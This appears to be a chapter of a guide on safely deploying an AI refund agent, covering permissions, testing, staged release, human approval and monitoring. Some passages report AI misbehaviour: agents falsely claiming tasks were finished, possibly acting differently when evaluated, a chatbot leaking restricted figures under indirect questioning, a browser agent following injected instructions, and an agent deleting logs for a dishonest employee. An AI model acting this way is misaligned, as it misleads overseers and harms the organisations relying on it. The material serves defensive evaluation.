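The easiest way to apply least privilege is to start with no permissions and add each one only when a specific task needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of agents with too much access: a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The refund agent needs permission to read orders and refund cards, but not to edit orders or charge cards. IMDA also recommends that permissions expire after a set time or at the end of a session,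 and that agents be unable to pass them to other agents.

Each agent needs its own identity and cryptographic keys, tied to a named person or department. If three agents share a key, the shop can't tell from the payment log which one used it, and can't cut off one without stopping all three. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping a register of approved agents, refusing any agent or key that isn't on it, and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. At the shop, this comparison could reveal a test version that a designer forgot to switch off.

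People can also use an agent with broad permissions to do things their own permissions don't allow. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. In a hypothetical case from the six agencies, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file on the company's devices. A dishonest employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. She doesn't have permission to delete those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them.

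IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. To prevent the log deletion, though, the system has to check the permissions of the person setting up the agent and of whoever makes each later request.

The rule has to be applied carefully in the shop, because customers aren't allowed to issue their own refunds. The agent's permission to pay refunds comes from the mandate, and the owner is responsible for it. Its permission to read data should come from the customer, so that it can open only what she could see in her own account. If an employee uses the agent to look something up, the employee's permissions should apply instead.

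Existing identity systems aren't well suited to this. IMDA notes that most are built for fixed permissions and one person per account, whereas an agent may act for many people with different rights or start further agents. The refund agent, for example, serves more than 80 customers an hour. One workable solution is to issue a temporary key for each request that gives access only to that customer's orders and expires when the request is closed.

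### What to test

Testers can give the agent old claims for which employees have already agreed on the right refund. The agent might pay the right $40 but open a stranger's order first, or check the delivery date only after paying. IMDA therefore wants testers to examine the whole sequence of steps, including whether the agent called the right tools with the right details in the right order.

Rare errors in single steps can also add up to frequent failures over a long sequence, as Shavit and colleagues point out. If the refund agent's five steps each succeed 99% of the time, with independent errors that no later step catches, the whole task succeeds only about 95% of the time. That would mean roughly 78 faulty cases a day among the 1,600 that the agent handles alone. Testing the steps separately shows which ones need improvement. One early builder of a troubleshooting agent had separate tests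 for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. The designers still need to test the whole task, because an agent that does each step well may not combine them correctly.

Testing compliance with the mandate requires trying to break it. If a tester asks for $400 and the model declines, she has tested the instruction but not the access rule, because no request reached the payment system. She should also send a $400 request to the payment system herself, using the agent's identity, and see whether the system refuses it.

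Passing a test once is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that handles a certain claim correctly nine times out of ten will probably pass a single test on that claim, but it has only a 12% chance of passing twenty in a row. Besides repeating tests, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest varying the tools available, the timing and whether other agents are present.

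If the shop splits the work between an agent that writes to customers and one that pays them, the designers have to test the two together as well. IMDA advises checking what happens to the other agents when an attacker has taken over one of them. A tester can play the hijacked writing agent, demand payments the mandate forbids, and see what the paying agent does.

The test environment should closely copy the real one, but use imaginary money and include realistic faults. For instance, the payment system could issue a refund but fail to confirm it, so that designers can see whether the agent checks if the refund went through or pays it again.

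Testers should check the payment records rather than rely on the agent's report. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. The agent that reset its email reported deleting the secret, but the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

People can't grade every result when there are thousands. Software can check sums and recipients, and another model can judge the agent's letters and reasoning, but that model also makes mistakes. In a joint test by Singapore and South Korea, human reviewers confirmed the general direction of the results but sometimes disagreed with the models that had graded them, according to BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*. Models playing users also misled some of the agents. A shop that uses a model as a pretend customer should read some of the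 model's messages before blaming the agent for a failure.

### Whether agents keep data apart

That joint test, by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, concerned leaks during ordinary work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* explains that researchers have paid much more attention to attacks. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding, and looked at five kinds of risk, including failure to recognise a password as sensitive or to distinguish colleagues from outsiders. Each institute built its own test environment to see whether the setup affected the findings. BABL AI reports that leaks often came from misunderstood context or invented details, and that agents sometimes skipped steps or assumed an action had worked.

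A better model may not solve this. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reports on a study in which leading models had violation rates of up to 51%, and more capable models leaked more. The 51% is a maximum, so the shop can't use it to estimate its own agent's rate.

In Singapore, the AI consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether managers at City Developments, a property company, could get figures from outside their own field through the company's internal chatbot. The chatbot gives managers figures on the company's homes, offices, hotels and finances. One agent checks what the user may see and passes the question to another agent that specialises in the subject.

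Knovel used seven user accounts and four domains of company data, giving 28 combinations. IMDA describes how testers logged in with a restricted account and moved gradually from permitted questions to indirect ones about forbidden data. For example, a tester using a property manager's account might lead up to asking about a hotel's revenue in the last quarter. Testers compared the replies with those an authorised account received, to tell whether a vague answer contained real figures. They also offered partly correct versions of the chatbot's hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

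The chatbot generally blocked direct requests, and in a fresh session it also refused an indirect one. But it complied when testers asked the same indirect question after several legitimate ones. Neither the long conversation nor the indirect wording was enough alone, so a tester who asked one question for each of the 28 combinations could easily have missed the leak.

The weakness was probably that models decided which domain a question belonged to. If each database had checked the user's own rights before returning a figure, the question's wording wouldn't have mattered.

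Knovel also found unreliable answers. The chatbot sometimes replied "unknown" when the figure existed. Knovel also cites two answers for the same property's average remaining lease, 0.02 and 0.0177 years, but this example is less convincing because the first could be the second rounded.

City Developments repaired the chatbot, and a second round of tests confirmed that the repair had closed the leak. The tests also showed that the chatbot now refused to explain how it reached its answers, although it had given such explanations before. Testing only the repaired part would have missed this. The whole exercise covered about 1,000 interactions and took Knovel around 240 hours and City Developments another 50. That is a lot of time for a small business, but not for a company that runs hotels.

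### What happened when agents used a browser

Access rules are harder to write for agents that operate a browser. Google and three Singapore government agencies tested such agents for about four months from August 2025. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes using these agents to check government websites, test the safety of chatbots, and help people apply for social assistance.

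The agents did the repetitive work well. They found the inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses that testers had planted on the websites. They also entered test questions into the chatbots almost without error, even in different languages, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*. They were worse at copying long replies, because they read the screen through screenshots. The model's content filters also interrupted the early safety tests by blocking the harmful questions the agents were supposed to ask.

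In the tests on applications for assistance, testers gave the agent personal details that the form didn't require. The agent entered some of them in a significant number of cases, though IMDA doesn't give a figure. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it had received as required. These two mistakes need different instructions, and the designers could tell them apart only because they had logged each step. Even so, it is safest not to give the agent details that the form doesn't require.

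In the trial, testers also tried prompt injection, considering what an attacker would do in each setting. An agent that tests chatbots has to read what they write, so the testers built a malicious chatbot. The agent sometimes followed the chatbot's instructions to visit other websites. A list of permitted websites would block most such visits, whether or not the model detected the attack.

Google sells AI agents and helped run the trial, so the praise for the agents' efficiency deserves some caution. The account of the failures is probably more reliable, because neither Google nor the government had much reason to exaggerate them.

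### Releasing an agent in stages

No test environment can include everything real customers will send, so the first weeks of use are partly a test too. IMDA suggests limiting who may use the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach during this period.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, used all three limits when it introduced the coding assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025. At first, it gave access only to its own employees, who were easier to train than programmers across the whole government. The assistants had only their built-in functions and couldn't connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Employees could use them only on non-critical systems that held less sensitive data.

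Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a protected route to a list of approved outside tools, and had specialists attack the safeguards. It added Claude Code in April 2026. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the assistants to programmers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. GovTech's own staff try the outside tools first, starting with the design program Figma. This order is sensible because the most experienced users get the newest tools. If new users got them, GovTech would struggle to tell whether the tool or the user had caused a problem.

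The lessons GovTech reports from the first phase are mostly about convenience. Network settings caused trouble, the planned route to outside tools was too complicated, and employees had to approve too many commands. To reduce approvals, GovTech let users run the assistant in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where some commands need no approval. For those commands, a technical barrier replaces a person's check, so safety depends on how well the barrier works. The case study doesn't mention any serious faults caught in the first phase, so it can't show how much danger the caution prevented.

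### How many error-free refunds are enough

The refund agent will eventually make 1,600 refunds a day on its own, but it can start with 5% of them, or 80 a day. This limits the possible payout to $8,000 a day and lets employees check every refund. If the first 300 contain no errors, what has the shop learned?

Let *p* be the true share of refunds that the agent gets wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of *n* correct refunds in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

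(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 error-free cases, which take about four days, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, it needs 3,000 error-free cases, which take about 38 days.

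The 95% means that an agent with an error rate of 1% or more would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's error rate is below 1%. The table shows how often different agents would pass.

| True error rate | Wrong refunds a day at 1,600 | Chance of 300 without an error | Chance of 3,000 without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 5% | Almost none |
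| 0.5% | 8 | 22% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.16 | 97% | 74% |

An agent that makes eight mistakes a day at full volume would therefore pass the four-day test more than one time in five. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the mistakes cost and how often employees make them, which the shop should measure before it requires the agent to make none.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

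- The 80 refunds are a random sample of all those the agent will handle. If the designers pick simple claims, or the four days miss the Christmas rush, the result says little about the rest.
- The cases are independent. Fifty claims about one bad batch of kettles may tell the shop hardly more than a single claim.
- Employees notice every error. If they catch only half, 300 clean cases support a limit of 2%, not 1%. They will notice more if they work out the refund before they see the agent's answer.
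- The agent, the policy and the customers stay the same. After a change to the prompt or the model, the old count no longer describes the agent in use.
- The shop decides on the number of cases in advance. If it simply starts again after each error, without fixing anything, even a poor agent will eventually manage 300 in a row.

A shop that wants to allow for one error should plan for about 475 cases, or six days, to support the same 1% limit.

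### What a clean run can't show

The rule of three also gives every mistake the same weight, though a careless reply to an injured customer matters far more than an extra $5. Messages from injured customers are rare, so a few hundred random cases may contain none. Designers have to write test cases for them deliberately and count those results separately.

Attackers make the error rate even less reliable, because it describes only the customers who wrote during the trial. If a fraudster later finds a message that makes the agent pay for undamaged goods, he will send it repeatedly, and the old rate will no longer predict how often the agent makes mistakes. Shapira and colleagues point out that one example is enough to prove a weakness, while proving that a system is robust takes extensive evidence. Their agents had far fewer restrictions than the shop's would, so their results show what can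 go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it will happen in the shop.

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues compared agents with self-driving cars, which reached the roads much later than planned partly because nobody could list every unusual situation in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still describes agent testing as a developing science. Because agents may behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, the designers should mix unmarked test claims in with the real ones.

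The shop should therefore increase the agent's share gradually, perhaps from 5% to 20% and then to all 1,600, and the owner should agree to each increase only after a clean run at the current stage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want organisations to be able to reduce an agent's access and return to an earlier version that worked. The designers should practise this before the first release, because if the switch back to employees fails while refunds are going wrong, the shop will have to either keep paying the wrong people or stop all refunds.

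## What users and approvers do, and whether human review works

Once the refund agent is in full use, the shop depends on people who didn't build the agent. Customers write to it, and employees give it tasks and approve its larger payments.

### Two kinds of user

IMDA distinguishes users who only interact with an agent from users who make it part of their work. The customer with the cracked kettle is in the first group. She needs to know that a machine is answering, what it may do, which of her data it reads and how to reach a person. Two or three sentences in the first reply are enough. The shop could tell her that the assistant can read her order and settle smaller refunds, that an employee decides on larger ones, and which number to call if she disagrees. It probably shouldn't publish the $100 limit, because some people would then claim $99.

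An employee who works through the agent needs the same information and some training. The most useful training covers the mistakes that the agent tends to make. X0PA, a company that sells recruitment software, teaches recruiters that its agents may misread unusual careers, judge candidates less reliably when there is little data about them, and miss things in an interview, such as how someone communicates. The shop's training might cover blurred photographs, customers with two recent orders, and sets in which only one item is broken. IMDA adds that an agent's written reasoning may not be the real cause of what it did, so employees shouldn't accept a good explanation as proof.

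### What users have to do

Employees who give an agent tasks have to make them clear, because the agent will fill any gap with an assumption. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a browser. The agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington state when it looked up ticket prices for a children's museum in Seattle, but not when it looked up prices for the city's aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. An employee should therefore tell the refund agent which kettle model and delivery dates to cover, and whether to send the replies or only draft them, instead of asking it to "deal with the kettle complaints".

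Employees also have to stay within the agent's mandate. If someone asks the refund agent to check a supplier's invoice, it may well give a plausible answer, but nobody has tested it on invoices.

Checking a result means comparing it with the thing it describes. One user of Magentic-UI ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the user believed the log, but the basket contained only two. Employees, like testers, should rely on the payment system rather than the agent's summary.

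Finally, users have to report faults, including those they have already corrected. An approver who changes a refund from $190 to $140 without reporting it saves the shop $50, but the designers won't find out that the agent confuses orders. If each case has a button that sends a report with the case number, reporting takes far less effort than filling in a separate form.

The shop can't expect much of this from customers. It can ask them for an order number and a clear photograph, but it has to design the agent for people who send neither.

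### Where to place checkpoints

IMDA recommends checkpoints for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, or unusual. Its example of an unusual action is a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as normal. Users may also set stricter limits on agents acting for them, such as requiring their approval for every purchase above a certain amount.

The refund agent's mandate already covers high stakes with its $100 limit. It doesn't yet cover unusual requests, and a $60 refund may deserve review if it is the customer's fifth that month. Ordinary software can count refunds, so the shop could easily add this checkpoint. But each new checkpoint leaves approvers less attention for the others.

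Sometimes the shop can make an action reversible instead of asking for approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and staged execution wherever the task allows. The shop could hold the agent's emails for ten minutes before sending them, so that automatic checks and employees have time to stop a bad one.

A checkpoint is useful only if the agent stops there. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked before 91% of the relevant actions and before every financial transaction. OpenAI considers the 91% figure an underestimate. This is a good result for trained behavior, but a limit enforced by the payment system is still safer.

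### How to word a request for approval

An approver has to understand quickly what will happen and what could go wrong. IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short, without long logs or raw data, but to include the risk of the action or how confident the agent is. It also suggests matching the form of the approver's answer to the decision. A yes or no is enough for opening a database, but someone reviewing a plan may need to edit it.

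Tencent, the Chinese technology company, does much of this in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its own engineers use. CodeBuddy can write, test and release software, and its default settings require more approval for riskier actions.

| Action | CodeBuddy's default |
|---|---|
| Reading files | No approval |
| Changing files | Approval, which lasts for one session |
| Running a typed command on the computer | Approval, which remains valid for that project or command |
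| Fetching something from the internet | Approval |
| Using an outside tool | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when a user first connects a new server |

Users and organisations can relax these settings for a harmless prototype or tighten them for a project with access to passwords or customers' data. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it also explains the command in ordinary language. In Tencent's example, the explanation for a hard-to-read line of code is that the agent will copy the whole database, compress the copy and save it in a backup folder, without changing the original.

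The explanation is a clear improvement, but it mainly covers whether the database will change. An approver responsible for privacy should also ask who can open the backup folder, because it will contain a second copy of everything.

Approval to change files expires after each session while approval to run a command is permanent, which is also odd because a command can do more damage. Tencent partly makes up for this by watching for suspicious commands and asking again even if the user has approved a similar one before. For instance, a user may have allowed the agent to download documentation from a website. If a later command downloads the same page and also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require a new approval. IMDA's case study doesn't report how many bad commands users have stopped.

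For the refund agent, a good request might read: "Pay $300 to the card used for this order? The customer says the mixer stopped working after nine days. The policy allows a full refund within 30 days. The photograph doesn't show the fault." The evidence should appear on the same screen, with buttons to pay, change the amount or take over the case. The last sentence matters most because it states what the agent couldn't confirm.

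### How often people approve without looking

Even a well-written request protects the shop only if someone reads it. The most direct test so far is in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. In the study, 1,053 paid testers did programming work in a test environment. At one point, the text of an ordinary permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

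Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions so that users don't have to. This model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers also risked little, because the code wasn't theirs. But the drop over a session should still be taken seriously, and the shop's approvers will see far more than 50 requests a day.

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. They may have stronger opinions about plans, though it also seems likely that they read plans but approve commands without reading them.

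Many people also avoid approval requests altogether. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking about typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Experienced users seem to give agents more freedom but interrupt them more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's figures show that new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users letting the agent run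 and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may make sense for programming, where a user can restore an earlier version of the code, but it would work badly for refunds, because the shop can rarely get the money back.

### Why people miss errors that look fine

Programmers often miss faults even when they know to look for them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks because of a fault in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden fault in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

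Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Asking approvers whether they are sure is therefore a weak safeguard.

Time was a better sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but people who succeeded also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps reading or thinking. The shop would therefore learn very little about how carefully an approver works by counting her clicks.

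Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, also affects people with professional training. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial in Pakistan in which physicians could consult ChatGPT while diagnosing six written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Those who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

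The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice in those three cases rather than harm from bad advice. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

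Trust may also grow with a system's early success. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

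### Evidence that the problem is smaller

Other experiments give much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Bad advice led them to change a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

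In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. At the shop, an approver with this tendency would refuse refunds that customers deserve.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. The pathology figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, and the military study seems to use the same method. Anthropic's figure is a share of dangerous commands only. If an agent is wrong one time in ten and approvers miss every error, the first method gives a rate of 10% and the second gives 100%.

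The choice of participants probably matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did something close to their real work. This is encouraging for the shop, because its approvers know the products and the policy. But they have to make the same kind of decision hundreds of times, and few of these experiments reproduce that. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to observe how people oversee AI in real work.

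Together, the experiments suggest that approvers will catch some errors, miss many, and do worse when the work is repetitive and the errors look plausible. The shop can't predict its own catch rate from these experiments.

### What makes review better

Correcting the agent should take no more effort than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. The shop should therefore ask for a written reason for both approvals and rejections or for neither, because asking only for rejections will encourage approvals.

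A warning about doubtful cases can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues told one group of physicians how accurate ChatGPT generally was and showed them a red, amber or green light for each case, based on the average rating of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than a group that saw only ChatGPT's advice, though with 72 participants the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

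Marking a requirement as met can mislead reviewers when the mark is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a screen that listed each requirement of a task, marked whether the agent had met it, and linked to the evidence. Twelve people used both this screen and an ordinary log to judge whether answers were correct. Their accuracy was nearly the same, with 37 of 48 judgements right using the screen and 35 of 48 using the log. They found errors faster with the screen, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but when they missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The marks reflected the agent's own reasoning, so they could be wrong in the same way as the answer.

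The shop should therefore show a signal only when there is a doubt, such as a photograph that doesn't match the order, and a separate check should generate that signal. A screen with no warning should look neutral, without a row of green ticks.

Seeing their own mistakes may help approvers as well. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions performed. The study had no group without this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

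### How much time 360 approvals take

If an approver spends two minutes on each of the refund agent's 360 daily approvals, the work takes 12 hours. At 20 seconds each, it takes two hours. The shop saves ten hours a day if its employees hurry, and nothing obvious goes wrong at first.

Two minutes is enough to read the message, look at the photograph, open the order and compare the claim with the policy. In 20 seconds, an approver can do little more than read the agent's summary and agree with it, so most of the 360 human decisions the shop records would repeat the agent's.

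Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. The shop can control how much time its approvers have. Before the launch, the owner should budget 12 hours a day for approvals, for example by having four employees spend three hours each. If the shop can't afford that, it should find another way to make the refunds safer or let the agent handle fewer of them. Spending less time on the same approvals would also save money, but it would remove most of the protection.

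### What a falling override rate means

IMDA suggests tracking how long approvers take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate). A low override rate may mean that approvers agree to everything without thinking, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

Let *q* be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that approvers catch. If they never reject a correct proposal, then:

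override rate = *q* × *c*

Suppose the rate falls from 6% in January to 2% in June. The table shows one possible starting point and two ways to reach the same 2%.

| Situation | Wrong proposals (*q*) | Errors approvers catch (*c*) | Override rate | Wrong refunds paid per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 60% | 6% | 14 |
| June, with a better agent | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 2 |
| June, with careless approvers | 10% | 20% | 2% | 29 |

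The owner's report would show the same 2% whether the shop was paying 2 wrong refunds a day or 29, so she needs to measure *c* separately.

To check whether human review works, a tester can take old claims with known answers, introduce a mistake in each, and mix them in with the real requests. In one claim, the proposed payment might be $300 for an item that cost $200. Another might include a photograph of a different product. The payment system has to identify these test claims and block them even if an approver accepts them.

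If approvers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of *c* is 80%. With only 50 cases, chance could easily have moved this figure by several points. The Wilson interval, a standard method for shares like this one, gives the range of plausible values. For a share *p* out of *n* cases, its ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, the result is 0.78 ± 0.11, or about 67% to 89%.

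This is precise enough to tell the two Junes apart, because a true catch rate of 20% would almost never produce 40 catches out of 50. The owner can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors get through. With an override rate of 2% and a catch rate of 80%, about 2.5% of the agent's proposals are wrong and the shop pays roughly two wrong refunds a day. Across the full range of catch rates, from 67% to 89%, it pays between one and four a day.

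The test is less useful for judging individual employees. Someone who catches 10 of 12 planted errors has a catch rate of 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 95%. The shop should therefore use the results to improve the screen, the workload and the training before it blames anyone. It should also tell approvers that it plants errors, but not when, because a secret test would probably damage their trust.

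Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If the tester uses only absurd sums, approvers will catch nearly all of them and still miss a refund for the wrong kettle. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that directly followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the results suggest that a visible failure makes people careful only for a short time. The shop should therefore spread planted errors through the whole day and not rely on one test a month to keep people alert.

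The formula doesn't count correct refunds that approvers wrongly reject. To find them, a second employee should review a sample of rejected refunds without being told they were rejected.

### Whether a human reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks policies that rely on human oversight can do harm. He argues that people often can't do what these policies ask of them. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. The agency and its supplier can also shift blame to the reviewer. Green would require the agency to prove that the system is suitable and that the planned oversight works before anyone uses it.

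In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite Green and share much of his diagnosis. Users of agents have to pursue their own goals, approve actions and foresee consequences all at once, while the agent produces more information than they can read. Existing rules specify what overseers should be able to do but rarely address whether they can. Unlike Green, Mitchell and colleagues concentrate on improving oversight. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and screens that help people regain their grasp of a task, and employers to treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of the agent.

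Some evidence suggests that human review can protect users, though it demands attention and can leave tasks unfinished. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the tricks when they were supervising an agent. They often avoided the tricks by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Some missed actions because they had to watch the agent's plan and the website at the same time.

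Another possible answer to Green is to replace the reviewer with software. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. But even after improvements, it missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it in separate tests, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. A classifier also can't be held accountable to a customer who has lost money.

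The disagreement is largely about whether an organisation must show that human review works before relying on it. Green's criticism is hard to answer if the organisation may assume that review works until something goes wrong. But if it must first measure the catch rate and publish a minimum, human review can pass or fail like any other safeguard. The shop could decide before launch that approvers must catch at least 70% of planted errors. If they don't, it should stop counting approval as a protection, and either lower the $500 limit or have employees work out those refunds themselves. Where the law requires human oversight, a failed test is a reason to fix the review process or withdraw the agent.

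### When people forget how to do the work

An approver who checks refunds but never decides one herself may slowly lose the ability to judge them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to take over when it fails.

Skill matters for catching errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, self-described beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a good approver knows refunds well, even if she has hardly used the agent.

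It is less certain that working with agents destroys such skill. One of the 12 people the same researchers interviewed about everyday AI use said their coding had become "rusty" from generating everything with AI. Mitchell and colleagues collect research that links long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But theirs is a position paper, and much of the research concerns older automation or chatbots. To show that agents cause the loss, researchers would have to follow similar employees with and without agents for months or years.

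New employees may be more at risk than experienced ones. Someone who joins the shop after the launch might approve thousands of refunds without ever having worked one out herself, and so never develop the skill. Experts can also trust an agent too much just outside their own field, for example when a programmer uses one to write code in an unfamiliar language.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognise fatigue, rotating them between tasks, and keeping up their knowledge of the work itself. IMDA also wants employees to maintain their basic skills, partly so that the business can continue if an agent fails. Neither source tests whether these remedies work, but the shop could try them inexpensively.

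The 40 or so requests a day that already go to employees involve large sums, injuries and legal claims, so they don't give approvers practice with ordinary claims. Each approver could also settle ten ordinary claims a week from the customer's first message, without seeing the agent's answer. At ten minutes a claim, this would take less than two hours a week. New employees should do this full-time for their first few weeks, before they approve anything. The shop can compare employees' decisions with the agent's as another check on both, and it will notice if an experienced employee's accuracy starts to fall.

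Practice won't be enough if the agent has to stop for a whole day. At five minutes a request, 2,000 requests take about 167 hours, a full day's work for more than 20 people. Few shops will keep that many employees in reserve. The owner should decide in advance which customers get an answer first, how long the others may wait, and which former refund staff in other departments can help.

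## What monitors do: logs, alerts, stopping an agent and handling incidents

Before the shop can call in former refund staff, somebody has to notice that the agent has gone wrong. Approvers see only the 360 refunds a day that need their consent, and the agent pays the other 1,600 on its own. Monitors are responsible for catching faults in those 1,600, which they do by watching the agent through logs and alerts.

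Speed matters because the agent issues 1,600 refunds a day, or about 67 an hour. If the shop takes $10 off everything in a sale but the agent refunds the list price, every refund is $10 too high.

| Time until somebody finds the fault | Customers affected, at most | Overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11 | $110 |
| 1 hour | 67 | $670 |
| One night (8 hours) | 533 | $5,330 |
| 1 day | 1,600 | $16,000 |
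| Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | 4,200 | $42,000 |

Few of these customers will complain. The limits in the mandate may not help either, since most of the refunds are below $100 and the daily total may stay below its maximum.

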